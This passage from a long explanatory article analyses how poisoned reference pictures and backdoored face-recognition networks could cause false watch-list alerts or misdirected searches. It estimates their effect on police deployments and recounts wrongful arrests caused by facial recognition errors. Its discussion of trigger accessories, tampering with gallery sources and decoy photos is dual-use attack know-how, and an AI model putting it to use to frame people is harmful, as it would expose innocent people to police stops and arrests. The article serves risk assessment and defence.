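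They then recruited ten people and photographed them with a webcam in several sessions over two days. The pictures went through the same detector and liveness model as in the worked example. Across more than 50 pairs of different people, the survival rate reached about 70%. When the two pictures in a pair came from different days, it fell to about 20%.

The 70% result is much higher than the 19.8% for the small square. If the researchers used the same formula, the liveness model must have accepted at least 70% of the faces with the note, compared with 20.5% of those with the pasted square. The triggers differed, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a liveness check may block a real object less often than the software tests imply.

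The 20% figure is more relevant to a watch-list, because staff enrol a picture once and the cameras may compare it with passers-by for months. Le Roux and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in conditions such as lighting, although they don't report which stage failed.

The simplified calculation for FIBA, in which two wearers had a similarity of a², shows how lighting could cause such a drop in the matching stage. If different light turns the shared part of one embedding by an angle θ, the similarity becomes

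a² cos θ

When a is 0.9, the pair matches at angles up to 64° with a threshold of 0.35, but only up to about 30° with a threshold of 0.7. A stricter watch-list threshold would therefore leave less room for changes in lighting between enrolment and the search.

The backdoor also failed when a hand covered two or more sides of the note, when someone crossed the note out or drew a large circle on it, or when squeezing it made the light fall unevenly. It still worked when the note had small dots or red writing on it. The researchers attribute the result for red writing to the word "test" on one of the notes they had photographed for training. The backdoor apparently worked with variations the network had learned in training but failed with some others.

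These were informal observations, and the main experiment was small. Even if 50 pairs were independent, a result of 70% would be consistent with a true rate from about 56% to 81%. The uncertainty is larger than that because there were only ten people, so the same faces appeared in many pairs.

### Distance, crowds and compressed video

Le Roux and colleagues did not test triggers at a distance, in a crowd or in compressed surveillance video, all of which could weaken a trigger. The small square was 15 pixels wide on a face 112 pixels wide. On a distant face only 37 pixels wide, as in the low-resolution test by Tian and colleagues, the square would shrink to about 5 pixels. Compression could then blur its colours, and another person's head could hide it completely. Sunglasses would cover more of the face and might survive better.

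Survival rates apply to single pictures, but a camera may record someone many times as they walk past, which could give the attack more chances. If each picture had a 20% chance of producing a false match and the chances were independent, ten pictures would produce at least one false match 89% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, because pictures taken seconds apart have similar lighting and are likely to fail together.

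The researchers used simple liveness models that sort faces into live and fake, and they caution that more advanced designs may behave differently. They also didn't test pipelines with backdoors in more than one network. All 20 pipelines consisted of research networks, so it is unknown how often a trigger would survive in the software that police forces use.

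## What the attack would need, and do, on a real watch-list

Most experiments with poisoned enrolment images simulate a door controlled by facial recognition, where people usually want the system to match them. When a street camera checks faces against a watch-list, the people on the list want to avoid a match, and nearly everyone else who passes doesn't expect one. The risk there depends on how the trigger would get into the reference picture, who would wear it and what the attacker would gain.

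### From a door to a street camera

Chen and colleagues and Wu and colleagues tested attacks in which a willing insider enrols, and Le Roux and colleagues assume that an attacker could hire one. On a police watch-list, officers choose the reference picture. The passer-by wearing the accessory isn't an accomplice either, and probably bought it because they liked it.

The attacker still needs the trigger in both pictures, since attempts to match entries enrolled without it largely failed. Le Roux and colleagues note that being able to match those entries would remove the need for an insider and leave systems much more exposed. Without that ability, the attacker has to get the accessory into the listed person's picture and then rely on strangers to wear it.

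FIBA's computed pattern is poorly suited to an attack on unsuspecting passers-by, because nobody would wear it by chance. Many people wear ordinary sunglasses, but a normal network is unlikely to match most of them to the poisoned image at a strict threshold. To make sunglasses a reliable trigger, the attacker would also have to poison the training data. The attacker would therefore probably have to tamper with both the network and the gallery, whereas FIBA at a door requires only a single picture.

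Passers-by don't cooperate with the attack, unlike the volunteers at the door terminals, who could adjust the pattern and try again. Someone walking down a street may look away or push up their sunglasses. But the camera may photograph them many times, and one false match is enough to raise an alert.

Daylight could be another obstacle. The accomplices in Wu and colleagues' UniID attack wear nothing unusual, which would help on a street. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time at 200 to 400 lux, a typical range for a room, but its success rate dropped to nearly 10% at 600 lux. Even an overcast day is usually brighter than 1,000 lux, although Wu and colleagues describe outdoor light as generally below 600. They attribute the drop in success to overexposed pictures, so a camera that adjusts well to bright light might not have this problem.

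### Who supplies the reference pictures

Door systems make it easy to submit a doctored picture. Wu and colleagues surveyed 52 people who had used facial recognition to identify themselves. Twenty-five had enrolled by having a picture taken on the spot, 12 had uploaded a photograph and 15 had done both. Forty-four said nobody had supervised them. Wu and colleagues name Hikvision and Invixium as manufacturers whose door systems let users upload their own pictures. They know of no system in which people or software examined such uploads.

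The survey probably overstates the problem for guarded buildings because it didn't separate door access from other uses, such as payment apps, where people naturally enrol alone. It also doesn't apply to police watch-lists, since the people on them don't enrol themselves.

A custody photograph is much harder to tamper with. An officer takes it, and the suspect has little control over the lighting or pose. The officer can ask the suspect to remove glasses but not a tattoo, and Wenger and colleagues found that even temporary tattoos made effective triggers. Once the photograph is in the police database, only employees, contractors who maintain the system and anyone who breaks in could alter it.

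Altering only the watch-list might not achieve much. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log of live facial recognition in London, gives the size of the list at each location. On 6 January, the list had 16,843 entries in Ilford and 16,834 in Harrow. The size varies like this throughout the year, which suggests that staff rebuild the list for each deployment. If so, a planted picture would disappear at the next rebuild unless it was also in the database they draw the list from.

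The Western Australia Police Force tested live facial recognition in 2026. Its *Overt Live Facial Recognition Trial* describes the alert list as "strictly controlled" and made up only of "lawfully held police images". But police can lawfully hold a photograph that someone else took, including one from a relative, a shop or a social media account. According to Biometric Update's *Western Australia police launch trial of NEC's live facial recognition*, the list could include missing people as well as suspects. Many missing people have never been in custody, so someone close to them would have to supply the picture. That person could doctor it, or innocently choose a holiday photo in which the missing person is wearing sunglasses.

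If police accept a picture from a partner agency, that agency's staff and sources have also had a chance to change it. A prison can photograph people under much the same conditions as a custody suite. A still from a shop's security camera shows the suspect in whatever they were wearing, and a social media picture is one the account holder chose to post.

British auditors have examined where police get their pictures, mainly from a legal point of view. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, found that the forces in South Wales and Gwent could demonstrate the "lawful provenance" of their watch-list images. But police databases contain millions of custody photographs of people who were never charged, according to Computer Weekly's *UK police continue to hold millions of custody images unlawfully*. The High Court ruled in 2012 that keeping such pictures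 was unlawful, and the biometrics commissioner for England and Wales has warned that police could still use them for facial recognition. The ICO did not answer when Computer Weekly asked what keeps these photographs off watch-lists.

Whether police hold a photograph lawfully is a separate question from whether someone has tampered with it, and a lawfully held photograph may still show a trigger. Good records of where a picture came from would still help an investigator trace a poisoned entry to whoever supplied it. The ICO made 107 recommendations to five police forces, including checks on accuracy and bias. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the forces accepted all of them at least in part.

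Shop watch-lists are more exposed. Rite Aid's staff uploaded pictures from security cameras and their own phones, so an employee with a grudge could have added anyone. Suspects also have more influence over their reference pictures than they would in a police station. To be enrolled in a particular pair of glasses, they only have to wear them while stealing in front of a camera. Of the watch-list cases, this is the most similar to the insider at the door.

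Anyone with a social media account can add pictures to a gallery that a company builds from photographs copied from the web. *FoggySight* (Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno, 2020) describes companies that collected photographs from sites such as Facebook, Twitter and the payment service Venmo, and sold searches to customers including the police. Such a company links each photograph to the account that posted it, so the account holder controls both the picture and the name that a search returns.

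Neither officers nor suspects would normally have access to the training data. Western Australia's trial used software from NEC, according to the Western Australia Police Force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026). An attacker would have to reach the manufacturer or one of its suppliers to plant a backdoor in such a product.

### An innocent wearer flagged as the listed person

Suppose that an attacker has managed all this at the railway station, where 50,000 people pass the camera in a day. One entry on the watch-list shows the trigger, 1 in 1,000 passers-by wear the same accessory, and the attack works on 20% of them. The expected number of false alerts is

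50,000 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 10

All ten alerts name the same listed person, although the system has flagged ten different people.

The 20% comes from the sticky-note experiment by Le Roux and colleagues, which paired pictures taken on different days. Here it stands for the chance that a wearer sets off an alert at any point while walking past the camera. The true figure could be higher, because the camera takes many pictures, or lower, because the experiment used a much looser threshold than a watch-list would.

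The result also depends heavily on how common the accessory is. The last column assumes that each passer-by has the same small chance of wearing the accessory and setting off an alert, regardless of the others:

| Share of people wearing the accessory | Wearers among 50,000 | Expected false alerts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 500 | 100 | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 10 | nearly 100% |
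| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1% |

A common accessory produces so many false alerts that the operator is likely to notice and delete the entry. With a very rare one, the poisoned entry can stay on the list for months without causing an alert. But the victim is then unlikely to wear the accessory by chance, so the attacker needs a way to get it onto their face, for example by giving them a pair of glasses as a present or supplying the safety glasses at their workplace.

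Even then, under the example's assumptions, a victim has only a 20% chance of being flagged each time they pass. Enrolling the victim's own photograph under the listed person's name would be more reliable. But with the accessory, the reference picture can show the person it names, so an official who compares the two will find nothing wrong. The attacker also doesn't need to know in advance who the victims will be.

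An accessory that is rare across a city can be common in one crowd. On 6 September 2026, the Metropolitan Police scanned 8,476 faces on Holloway Road in London before a football match between Arsenal and Chelsea. If 1 in 20 of those people had been wearing the same free sunglasses, and an entry on the watch-list had shown them too, the calculation would give

8,476 × 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 85

false alerts in a little over two hours. A demonstration where many people wear the same mask would carry a similar risk. The attacker could use this to single out a whole group for police attention.

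### Ten false alerts compared with live deployments

Police forces report very few false alerts. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) announced an annual report on the force's use of the technology from September 2024 to September 2025. The report counted 10 false alerts among more than three million faces, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*.

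Entries in the force's deployment log from 1 January to 7 September 2026 add up to about 4.07 million faces, 2,435 alerts and 13 confirmed false alerts. No deployment had more than two confirmed false alerts.

Western Australia's trial began on 22 June 2026, according to the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, and ended on 31 October. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the trial scanned 1,380,882 faces and produced nine incorrect alerts. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports one false match among more than 500,000 faces in a trial by London's railway police.

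| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Faces per false alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | about 300,000 |
| Metropolitan Police, January to 7 September 2026 | about 4.07 million | 13 | about 313,000 |
| Western Australia, June to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 9 | about 153,000 |
| London railway police | over 500,000 | 1 | over 500,000 |

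At the Metropolitan Police's rate for 2026, a day with 50,000 passers-by would produce an average of 0.16 false alerts, or about one every six such days. The ten from the poisoned entry would stand out. On 23 July, the force compared 50,465 faces at Oxford Circus with a list of 18,100 entries. The system raised 12 alerts, and officers confirmed 11 as true and none as false.

The log lists the twelfth alert at Oxford Circus as true but unconfirmed. It contains nearly 40 such alerts, three times the number of confirmed false ones. If some of them were wrong, the real error rate is higher. In a few rows the categories don't add up to the total, which leaves about six more alerts uncategorized.

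Dividing the 13 false alerts by all the comparisons gives a false match rate of about one in 5.5 billion, on lists of around 17,700 entries. That is slightly better than the rough figure of one in 4 billion from NIST's tests on mugshots, even though a street camera takes worse pictures. A strict threshold could explain this, but it would also make the system miss more people on the list. The log can't show how many it missed.

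Police in Western Australia reported an error rate of 0.00065%, which is their nine errors divided by all the faces scanned. Civil Liberties Australia, a campaign group, disputes this calculation. For an officer deciding whether to stop someone, the share of alerts that are wrong is more useful. The system raised 292 alerts, according to EconoTimes' *Western Australia Facial Recognition Trial Reports 122 Arrests, Alert Links Unspecified* (2026), so about 3% were wrong. In London, the share was about 0.5%.

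Western Australia had twice as many false alerts per face as London, despite a much shorter list. The list held about 4,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*. With the same software and settings, a shorter list should produce fewer false alerts. In an evaluation of the system used by police in Essex, England, the false match rate fell from 1 in 5,700 people with 18,000 reference pictures to 1 in 57,000 with 1,800, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*.

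A poisoned entry adds the same number of false alerts whatever the length of the watch-list, because they all come from comparisons with one picture. At the Essex rates, 50,000 passers-by would produce about 0.9 ordinary false alerts with the short list and 9 with the long one. The poisoned entry would add ten in both cases. The total would rise from about one to eleven with the short list but only roughly double with the long one, and an operator who looked only at the daily total might mistake that increase for ordinary variation.

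Counting false alerts separately for each entry would expose the attack much sooner. Ordinary false alerts are spread over many entries, although some faces cause more of them than others. If 18,000 entries were all equally likely to cause an error, two ordinary false alerts would have a 1 in 18,000 chance of falling on the same entry.

The same count could expose a rarer accessory, given enough time. If 1 in 100,000 Londoners wore it and the poisoned entry had been on every list from January to early September 2026, it would have caused about eight false alerts, compared with the 13 that the force confirmed. Eight extra alerts over nearly 250 deployments would hardly have changed the published figures, but it would be very hard to explain so many on one entry as chance.

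### A wanted person reported under another name

A trigger can also divert a match from the right entry to a wrong one. Suppose that a wanted man, Daniel, has an ordinary photograph on the watch-list, and that another entry shows someone else wearing the trigger. If Daniel wears the trigger when he walks past the camera, the system could match him to the other person's entry instead of his own.

The simplified calculation for FIBA gives an idea of what happens. Daniel's similarity to the poisoned entry is a², where a is again the part of the embedding that comes from the trigger. His own photograph has no trigger in it, so only the personal part b can match, and his similarity to it is at most

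b = √(1 − a²)

The poisoned entry scores higher than Daniel's own entry once a exceeds about 0.79. When a is 0.9, the poisoned entry scores 0.81 and Daniel's own scores no more than 0.44. At a threshold of 0.7, the system would report only the wrong name. At 0.35, it would report both names, unless the product shows operators only the best match.

Daniel would usually be better off with no alert, and large sunglasses might prevent one without a poisoned gallery. A wrong name is more useful to him in a search without a threshold, because a detective who expects a list of candidates may investigate the wrong one and never learn that Daniel was in the gallery. The wrong name could also help him during a stop, if he can prove that he isn't the person in the alert.

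FoggySight is a proposal to misdirect searches in this way to protect the privacy of people whose photographs a search company has already copied. They can't withdraw those pictures or control what they look like when a stranger photographs them in the street. Evtimov and colleagues therefore suggest that volunteers, called protectors, post slightly altered photographs of themselves as decoys. The alterations move each decoy's embedding close to the embeddings of real photographs of the person who wants protection. When someone searches for that person, the decoys appear among the nearest results and push the real photographs down the list.

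The researchers measure closeness by the squared distance between two embeddings after scaling both to length 1. This equals

D = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

where a and b now stand for the two embeddings. The distance is smallest when the cosine is largest, so this measure ranks the gallery in the same order as cosine similarity.

They compared several targets for the decoys, and the average of the protected person's embeddings worked best. A simple model helps explain why. Suppose the embeddings of one person's pictures scatter randomly around a centre, at an average squared distance of v. The average squared distance between two of those pictures is then 2v, but between a new picture and a decoy at the centre it is only v. The decoy would therefore often be closer to the new picture than the person's own photographs are.

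When the protectors had access to the search company's network, they needed two to four times as many decoys as there were real photographs of the person in the gallery. Without access, they had to alter the decoys more strongly and post more of them. With suitable settings, the method still reduced correct identifications by Microsoft's Azure Face service to under 10%. Evtimov and colleagues caution that the scheme needs more thorough testing before people rely on it.

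The Azure service returned only the closest match, which made it easier for decoys to displace the correct one. The method would be much less effective against a watch-list that reports every entry above a threshold, because the decoys would add wrong names to the alert without removing the right one.

FoggySight demonstrates that people with no special access could poison a gallery that a company copies from the web. The method also puts the volunteers who post the decoys at risk, because a police search of such a gallery for the protected person would lead to the volunteers' accounts. A criminal could use the same method to direct a search towards someone who hadn't agreed to take part, provided the criminal could post a decoy under that person's name.

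### Alerts that operators stop trusting

An attacker may simply want the system to raise so many false alerts, no matter whom it flags, that staff begin to ignore it. Operators in London currently have good reason to trust an alert, since only about 1 in 200 is false. If the ten false alerts from the station example had happened at Oxford Circus on 23 July, they would have been 10 of the day's 22 alerts.

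The effect would be larger where genuine alerts are rare. During three operations at the Perth Royal Show, police in Western Australia scanned 223,749 faces and received 15 alerts, according to Bot Mutiny. If 1 in 1,000 visitors had worn the accessory, a poisoned entry would have added about 45 false alerts, three for every alert the police received. The trial on London's railways cost £320,000 and didn't lead directly to any arrests, so even a few more false matches would have made its record look much worse. Liang reports that London is expanding its use of the technology anyway, which suggests that managers don't judge a system by its alerts alone.

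This attack is hard to keep up because all the false alerts carry the same name. Once operators notice, they can remove the entry and the system works normally again. But the attacker could be a wanted person who hopes that police will delete their entry, or learn to ignore it, because it matches everyone in a certain pair of glasses. Police could keep the entry usable by replacing the poisoned picture with a clean one, if they have one.

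A backdoor in the network would be harder to deal with. If its trigger were a popular model of glasses, every entry showing those glasses could match anyone wearing them. With 20 such entries, one passer-by in the glasses could set off alerts for up to 20 people at once. Operators would quickly realise that something was wrong, but deleting one entry would barely help. They might raise the threshold or switch the system off, but either way they would miss some of the people they were looking for.

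Distrust can also hide an attack that is already under way, because staff who ignore alerts don't record which entries caused the false ones. When false alerts are as rare as they are in London, staff can investigate each one.

### Whether anyone has poisoned a working watch-list

Chen and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Le Roux and colleagues tested their attacks in experiments with volunteers or collections of test pictures. No false alert in the published figures from London and Western Australia is attributed to tampering, and the FTC did not allege tampering in its case against Rite Aid. None of these sources documents a deliberate poisoning of a watch-list in use.

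The published figures are also unlikely to reveal a poisoned entry, because the Metropolitan Police reports the number of false alerts for each deployment but not which entries caused them or what the people involved were wearing. The low totals make it unlikely that an entry on the London watch-list has been matching people who wear a common accessory at close to the rate in the station example, but they can't rule out a poisoned entry whose trigger hardly anyone wears.

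## What happens to a person who is wrongly matched

A false match may do no harm if a reviewer rejects it. Otherwise, it can lead to a police stop, an arrest and a criminal charge. The arrests described here followed ordinary errors, and none is a known case of poisoning, but a planted error would go through the same reviewers, officers and judges.

How police use the system affects who is wrongly blamed. With a live watch-list, officers may mistake a passer-by for a listed person. When a detective searches a gallery for a face from a crime scene, the software may return an innocent person whose picture is in the gallery. A poisoned entry could cause either error. A live camera could flag a stranger wearing the trigger glasses, and a search for a thief who wore those glasses could return the person named on the entry.

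### From a live alert to an arrest

When a live system raises an alert, an operator can compare the camera frame with the reference picture before anyone approaches the person. An officer can then ask the person to take off their glasses, and can check their name and documents. If police hold the listed person's fingerprints, they can also compare them with those of the person stopped.

In September 2023, facial recognition software at a casino in Reno, Nevada, matched Jason Killinger, a truck driver, with a banned man on the casino's watch-list. Killinger showed a police officer his identification, but the officer trusted the match and arrested him. Fingerprints taken at the jail showed he was not the banned man, and he later sued the officer.

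Someone flagged because of a trigger could have the same problem. Their documents would show a different name from the one on the alert, but an officer who believed the match might decide the documents were false. Fingerprints are a better check because they don't depend on the face, but in Reno they came only after the arrest.

### The Jacksonville arrests

Most of the known wrongful arrests began with a search for a face from a crime scene. One of the most detailed accounts is *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), which the ACLU of Florida filed for Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers. It gives his side of the case, which the court has not yet decided.

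In November 2023 a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. An officer photographed a computer screen showing the security video, and the local sheriff's office apparently used those photographs for its facial recognition search. The man's face was turned away from the camera and partly in shadow. The search covered FACES, a Florida police database that held over 38 million images in 2022, including mugshots and driving licence photographs.

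A sergeant reported a "93% match" to Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. The number was a similarity score, not a probability. The sergeant apparently didn't tell the investigating officer how many other people the search had returned or how high they had scored.

The police had several chances to catch the error:

| Stage | What happened | What could have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
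| Picture | Police apparently searched with photographs of a screen | A copy of the video itself, or footage of the man's earlier visits |
| Search | The sergeant reported one name and score | The other candidates and their scores |
| Phone call | Dillon denied involvement and described a scar from his hairline to his nose | A comparison of the scar with the video |
| Photo line-up | The restaurant manager picked Dillon, two months after the incident | A line-up for the girl, who never saw one |
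| Number plate search | Cameras had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county | Telling the judge |
| Warrant | The officer left out the phone call and the number plate result | A supervisor's review of the application |

The manager had also told the officer that the man was a regular customer, which was unlikely for someone who lived 300 miles away. The officer left that statement out of the warrant application too. Payment records from the restaurant might have identified the real customer, but according to the ACLU of Florida, the police apparently never asked for them.

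A deputy from another county arrested Dillon at home in August 2024. When Dillon protested, the deputy replied that it wasn't his department's investigation. An officer making an arrest for another department has a warrant signed by a judge and may know nothing about the facial recognition search that led to it, so the arrest is unlikely to expose the error.

Dillon spent the night in jail and paid $1,500 for his release, with the title to his truck as security. He couldn't work for about a month, during the most profitable part of the crab season. Prosecutors dropped the charges in October, but clearing the arrest from his record took nearly a year, and his mugshot stayed on some websites.

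The same sheriff's office was involved in other wrongful arrests. It had Jalil Richardson brought from Charlotte, North Carolina, over a car theft, and he spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes the case of a 38-year-old man it calls "Nick." The case cost him $45,000 and led a court to separate him from his daughter. A judge ordered the police report expunged, but it was not.

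### Six months in jail

Angela Lipps was also far from the crime. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, used facial recognition to link her to a bank fraud suspect. In July 2025 US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was looking after four young children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

Ratanpal (2026) reports in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* that Lipps's bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crime, and that she says she had never been to North Dakota. She still spent six months in jail. Fargo's police chief later admitted that his department had made errors, and apologised to the community but not to Lipps. She is suing the city and a detective for $10 million, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition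 match* (2026).

Searching a larger gallery is more likely to turn up a lookalike who lives far from the crime. With a false match rate of one in a million, a search of 38.5 million images would return an average of 38.5 matches to strangers. Most of these people would probably live far from the crime, so checking where a suspect was at the time can be an effective way to test a match. Lipps's bank records could have cleared her before her arrest if the police had obtained them.

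The same test could expose a planted error. Suppose a thief wears the trigger glasses and a search returns Carl, the person named on a poisoned entry. If Carl was at work in another city, his phone and bank records could clear him, however high the match score was. A live alert is harder to disprove this way because the flagged passer-by really is where the camera saw them, and only their identity is in dispute.

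### The Kentucky ruling

Alain Vizcay Osorio spent time in jail after police in Florence, Kentucky, suspected him of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. He then sued the detective, whom he accuses of relying solely on a facial recognition match.

In November 2026 a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, allowed the lawsuit to proceed. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they have violated a clearly established right.

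The judge ruled on the detective's request to dismiss the case, before any trial, and has not found that the detective broke the law. The detective denies wrongdoing. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling, because it comes from a trial court.

Judge Meredith saw good reason to believe that the detective would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. A judge asked to sign a warrant is one of the last people who can stop a wrongful arrest, but normally relies on what the police put in the application. In Dillon's case, the judge read about the 93% match but not about the evidence against it.

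The ruling leaves open how much corroboration is enough. An officer might argue that a witness who picked the suspect from a line-up had corroborated the match. Detroit and Indiana prohibit arrests based only on a facial recognition result followed by a photo line-up, according to the ACLU of Florida.

### How well people check a proposed match

Even professionals make many mistakes when comparing photographs of strangers. The ACLU of Florida cites an average error rate of about 30% among professional facial examiners in simulated facial recognition tasks. That average doesn't separate missing the right person from accepting the wrong one, and only the second error would let a false match through.

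Reviewers may also trust the software too much, a tendency known as automation bias. In a memo to police about suspected bank fraud in Maryland, a bank investigator wrote that an alert based on facial recognition had suggested Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma (quoted in ACLU, 2026). He then compared her arrest photographs with stills from the bank's cameras and concluded that she was the suspect. Police arrested her in 2021, and the ACLU of Florida counts her arrest among those caused by an incorrect search result.

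The investigator looked at the pictures himself, as many police policies require. But a false match could look convincing because he already knew whom the software had suggested, and the software had selected Williams for her facial resemblance to the suspect.

In more than half of the 15 wrongful arrests that the ACLU of Florida counts, a witness also picked the person the software had wrongly suggested. This share doesn't measure how often line-ups fail in general, because a case is less likely to end in an arrest and enter the count when the witness rejects the false match.

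### What sunglasses do to human judgement

Sunglasses make faces harder to recognize for people as well as for software. In *Face masks are less effective than sunglasses in masking face identity* (2023), Or, Ng and colleagues showed volunteers a series of faces, then tested whether they could tell those faces from new ones. Some faces were uncovered, and others had sunglasses or surgical masks.

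The researchers measured how well people told the two groups apart with a statistic called sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of previously shown faces that people recognised, and F is the share of new faces that they wrongly thought they had seen before. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means people were guessing.

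Sunglasses reduced people's ability to tell previously seen faces from new ones (d′) more than masks did. Both coverings also made people more likely to say they had seen a face before, a bias that did not appear with uncovered faces. In watch-list checks, this bias would lead people to accept more false matches.

An invented example shows why the bias matters. A reviewer who accepts 84% of genuine matches and 16% of false ones has a d′ of about 2. If sunglasses reduce it to 1, the reviewer might accept 69% of genuine matches and 31% of false ones. But a reviewer with the same d′ of 1 and a stronger tendency to say yes might accept 84% of genuine matches and 50% of false ones.

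People did worst when a face was covered only while they learned it or only while they tried to recognise it. Their sensitivity was better when the face was covered both times, though still lower than for uncovered faces. So sunglasses in both pictures don't necessarily confuse people more than sunglasses in one, but they make false matches by software more likely.

This was a memory test, but a watch-list operator can look at both pictures at once. Or and colleagues describe an experiment by Graham and Ritchie that is closer to an operator's task, in which people compared two faces side by side. They were less accurate when one or both faces had sunglasses than when neither did. Earlier side-by-side tests with masks also found lower sensitivity, but the bias varied between experiments. It is therefore uncertain whether operators would have the same bias towards "yes" as the volunteers in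 the memory test.

### Whether a reviewer would catch a match caused by glasses

A false match caused by a trigger should often be easier to catch than an ordinary one, because ordinary false matches tend to involve people who look alike. With a strong trigger, the passer-by and the listed person may have nothing in common but the glasses, and may differ in age, sex or skin colour. If the gallery photograph is clear, an operator could reject many of these matches at a glance.

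But staff sometimes act on a match even when the two people look obviously different. Rite Aid employees called the police on a Black woman after facial recognition matched her to a picture of a white woman.

The match is harder to reject when the passer-by resembles the listed person. Large glasses hide the eyes, which people rely on heavily to recognise a face, so an operator may give more weight to hair and face shape, which many people share. If the glasses are unusual, the operator may count them as evidence of a match, since a wanted person could well own only one pair.

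The station example gives an idea of what imperfect review would mean. The poisoned entry there produced ten false alerts in a day. If operators wrongly accepted 30% of them, officers would stop an average of three people, and there would be only about a 3% chance that they stopped nobody:

0.7^10 ≈ 0.028

If operators accepted only 5%, officers would stop someone on about 40% of such days. These figures treat the ten decisions as independent, but an operator who had already seen several strangers in the same glasses match one watch-list entry would probably become suspicious.

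Review would be more reliable if the operator compared the passer-by with a second photograph of the listed person, without glasses, or if an officer asked the passer-by to take theirs off. Either step would remove the glasses from one side of the comparison, and doing both would remove them from both sides.

These steps would help less against other poisoned pictures, such as morphs. A morph resembles everyone blended into it, so a reviewer could compare two clear faces closely and still accept the match.

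### When the same error looks like confirmation

In Dillon's warrant application, the officer wrote that the manager had picked the same man facial recognition had identified. A reader could easily take this as two separate pieces of evidence against Dillon. The ACLU of Florida argues that the line-up only repeated the software's error.

A photo line-up normally contains one suspect and several fillers, who are people known to be innocent. Police choose fillers who resemble the suspect. If the software has wrongly selected someone who looks like the culprit, that person will probably look more like the culprit than any of the fillers do. A witness who honestly picks the closest face will then pick the innocent suspect.

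The effect on the evidence can be calculated. If p is the chance that the suspect is guilty before the line-up, the chance after the witness picks them is

p · h / ( p · h + (1 − p) · f )

where h is the chance that the witness picks a guilty suspect and f is the chance that the witness picks an innocent one. Suppose that p is 50% and h is 60%. If an innocent suspect stands out no more than the fillers, f might be 10%, and a pick would raise the chance of guilt to 86%. If the software has chosen a close lookalike, f might be 40%, and the same pick would raise it only to 60%.

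The ACLU (2024) made a similar argument in a brief for Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police wrongfully arrested in 2023 after a facial recognition search and a line-up. The ACLU called a witness identification based solely on such a search "inherently suggestive".

With a poisoned entry, the result of the line-up would depend on which photograph police used. Carl may look nothing like the thief apart from the glasses. If police used the gallery picture and none of the fillers had glasses, a witness who remembered the glasses might pick Carl for that reason alone. If they used an ordinary photograph, Carl would look no more like the thief than anyone else, and the line-up would be a fair test.

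A second search with the same software doesn't independently confirm a match. Searching again with the same picture will normally give the same score if nothing in the system has changed. A new picture of the same person in the same glasses is also likely to match, because the glasses caused the first match.

An investigator who treats repeated matches as independent could badly overestimate the evidence against a wrongly matched person. If two ordinary false matches were independent and each had a one-in-a-million chance, the chance of both would be one in a trillion. But if an accessory triggers the false match in 90% of pictures, a second match after the first has a 90% chance, so it adds almost no evidence.

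Software from another vendor would be a better check, though still imperfect. A backdoor in one vendor's network wouldn't normally exist in another's unless both vendors had used the same poisoned data or the same supplier. But a pattern like the one Chen and colleagues designed could fool both networks, since theirs worked on several networks that weren't used to design it. If police gave the second vendor the same reference picture, any other fault in that picture would affect the second check too.

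Someone wrongly matched once may come up again in other investigations. Dillon's photographs are still in FACES, according to the ACLU of Florida, and a sheriff's deputy had also named him as a suspect after a facial recognition search about a bar fight. A second result may only mean that the person's face or picture matches easily, but it can look like a pattern of behaviour.

### The police case and the civil liberties reply

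Police argue that facial recognition provides valuable leads. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) writes in a model policy for local departments that the technology improves criminal investigations and public safety, but that a match alone does not establish probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest in the United States. Under such a policy, a false match should take up some of an investigator's time but have no consequences for the wrongly matched person.

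The low rate of confirmed false alerts in London supports the police argument for live watch-lists, if staff check each alert. Supporters of searches of crime scene pictures can point to the small number of publicly known errors. Police run more than 8,000 searches a month on FACES alone, while the ACLU of Florida counts 15 known wrongful arrests in the whole country.

A match can also lead detectives to other evidence when they have no suspect. In Cleveland, police investigating a fatal shooting in 2024 had a video too unclear for them to identify anyone. A facial recognition search gave them several possible names, including Qeyeon Tolbert's. Police searched his home and found evidence, and prosecutors then charged him with murder. His guilt is for a court to decide.

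Civil liberties groups reply that officers often ignore the rule that a match is only a lead. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, cites a Washington Post investigation that found officers routinely arresting the most likely match without investigating first. His organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wants a ban on police use of the technology, however accurate it becomes.

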